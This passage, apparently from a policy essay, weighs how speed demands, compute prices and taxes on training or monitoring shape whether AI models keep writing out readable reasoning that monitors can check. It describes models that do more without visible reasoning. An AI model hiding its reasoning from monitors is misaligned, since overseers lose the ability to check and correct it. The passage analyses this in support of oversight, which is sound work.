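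Demand for speed may matter more than any of these policies. The method that made answers about 8 per cent cheaper also made the reasoning phase 42 times faster, and a company whose customers are waiting for answers might adopt it for the speed alone.

Cheaper compute wouldn't clearly protect readable reasoning either. It makes long reasoning chains and monitors more affordable, but it also lets developers train better base models, which Pachocki and colleagues found can do more without writing out their reasoning. Cheap inference and expensive training would favor readability most. A government could push prices that way by taxing only training, or by exempting providers' monitoring from a compute tax. The exemption would make monitoring cheaper, but developers would still save money by having their models write less reasoning.
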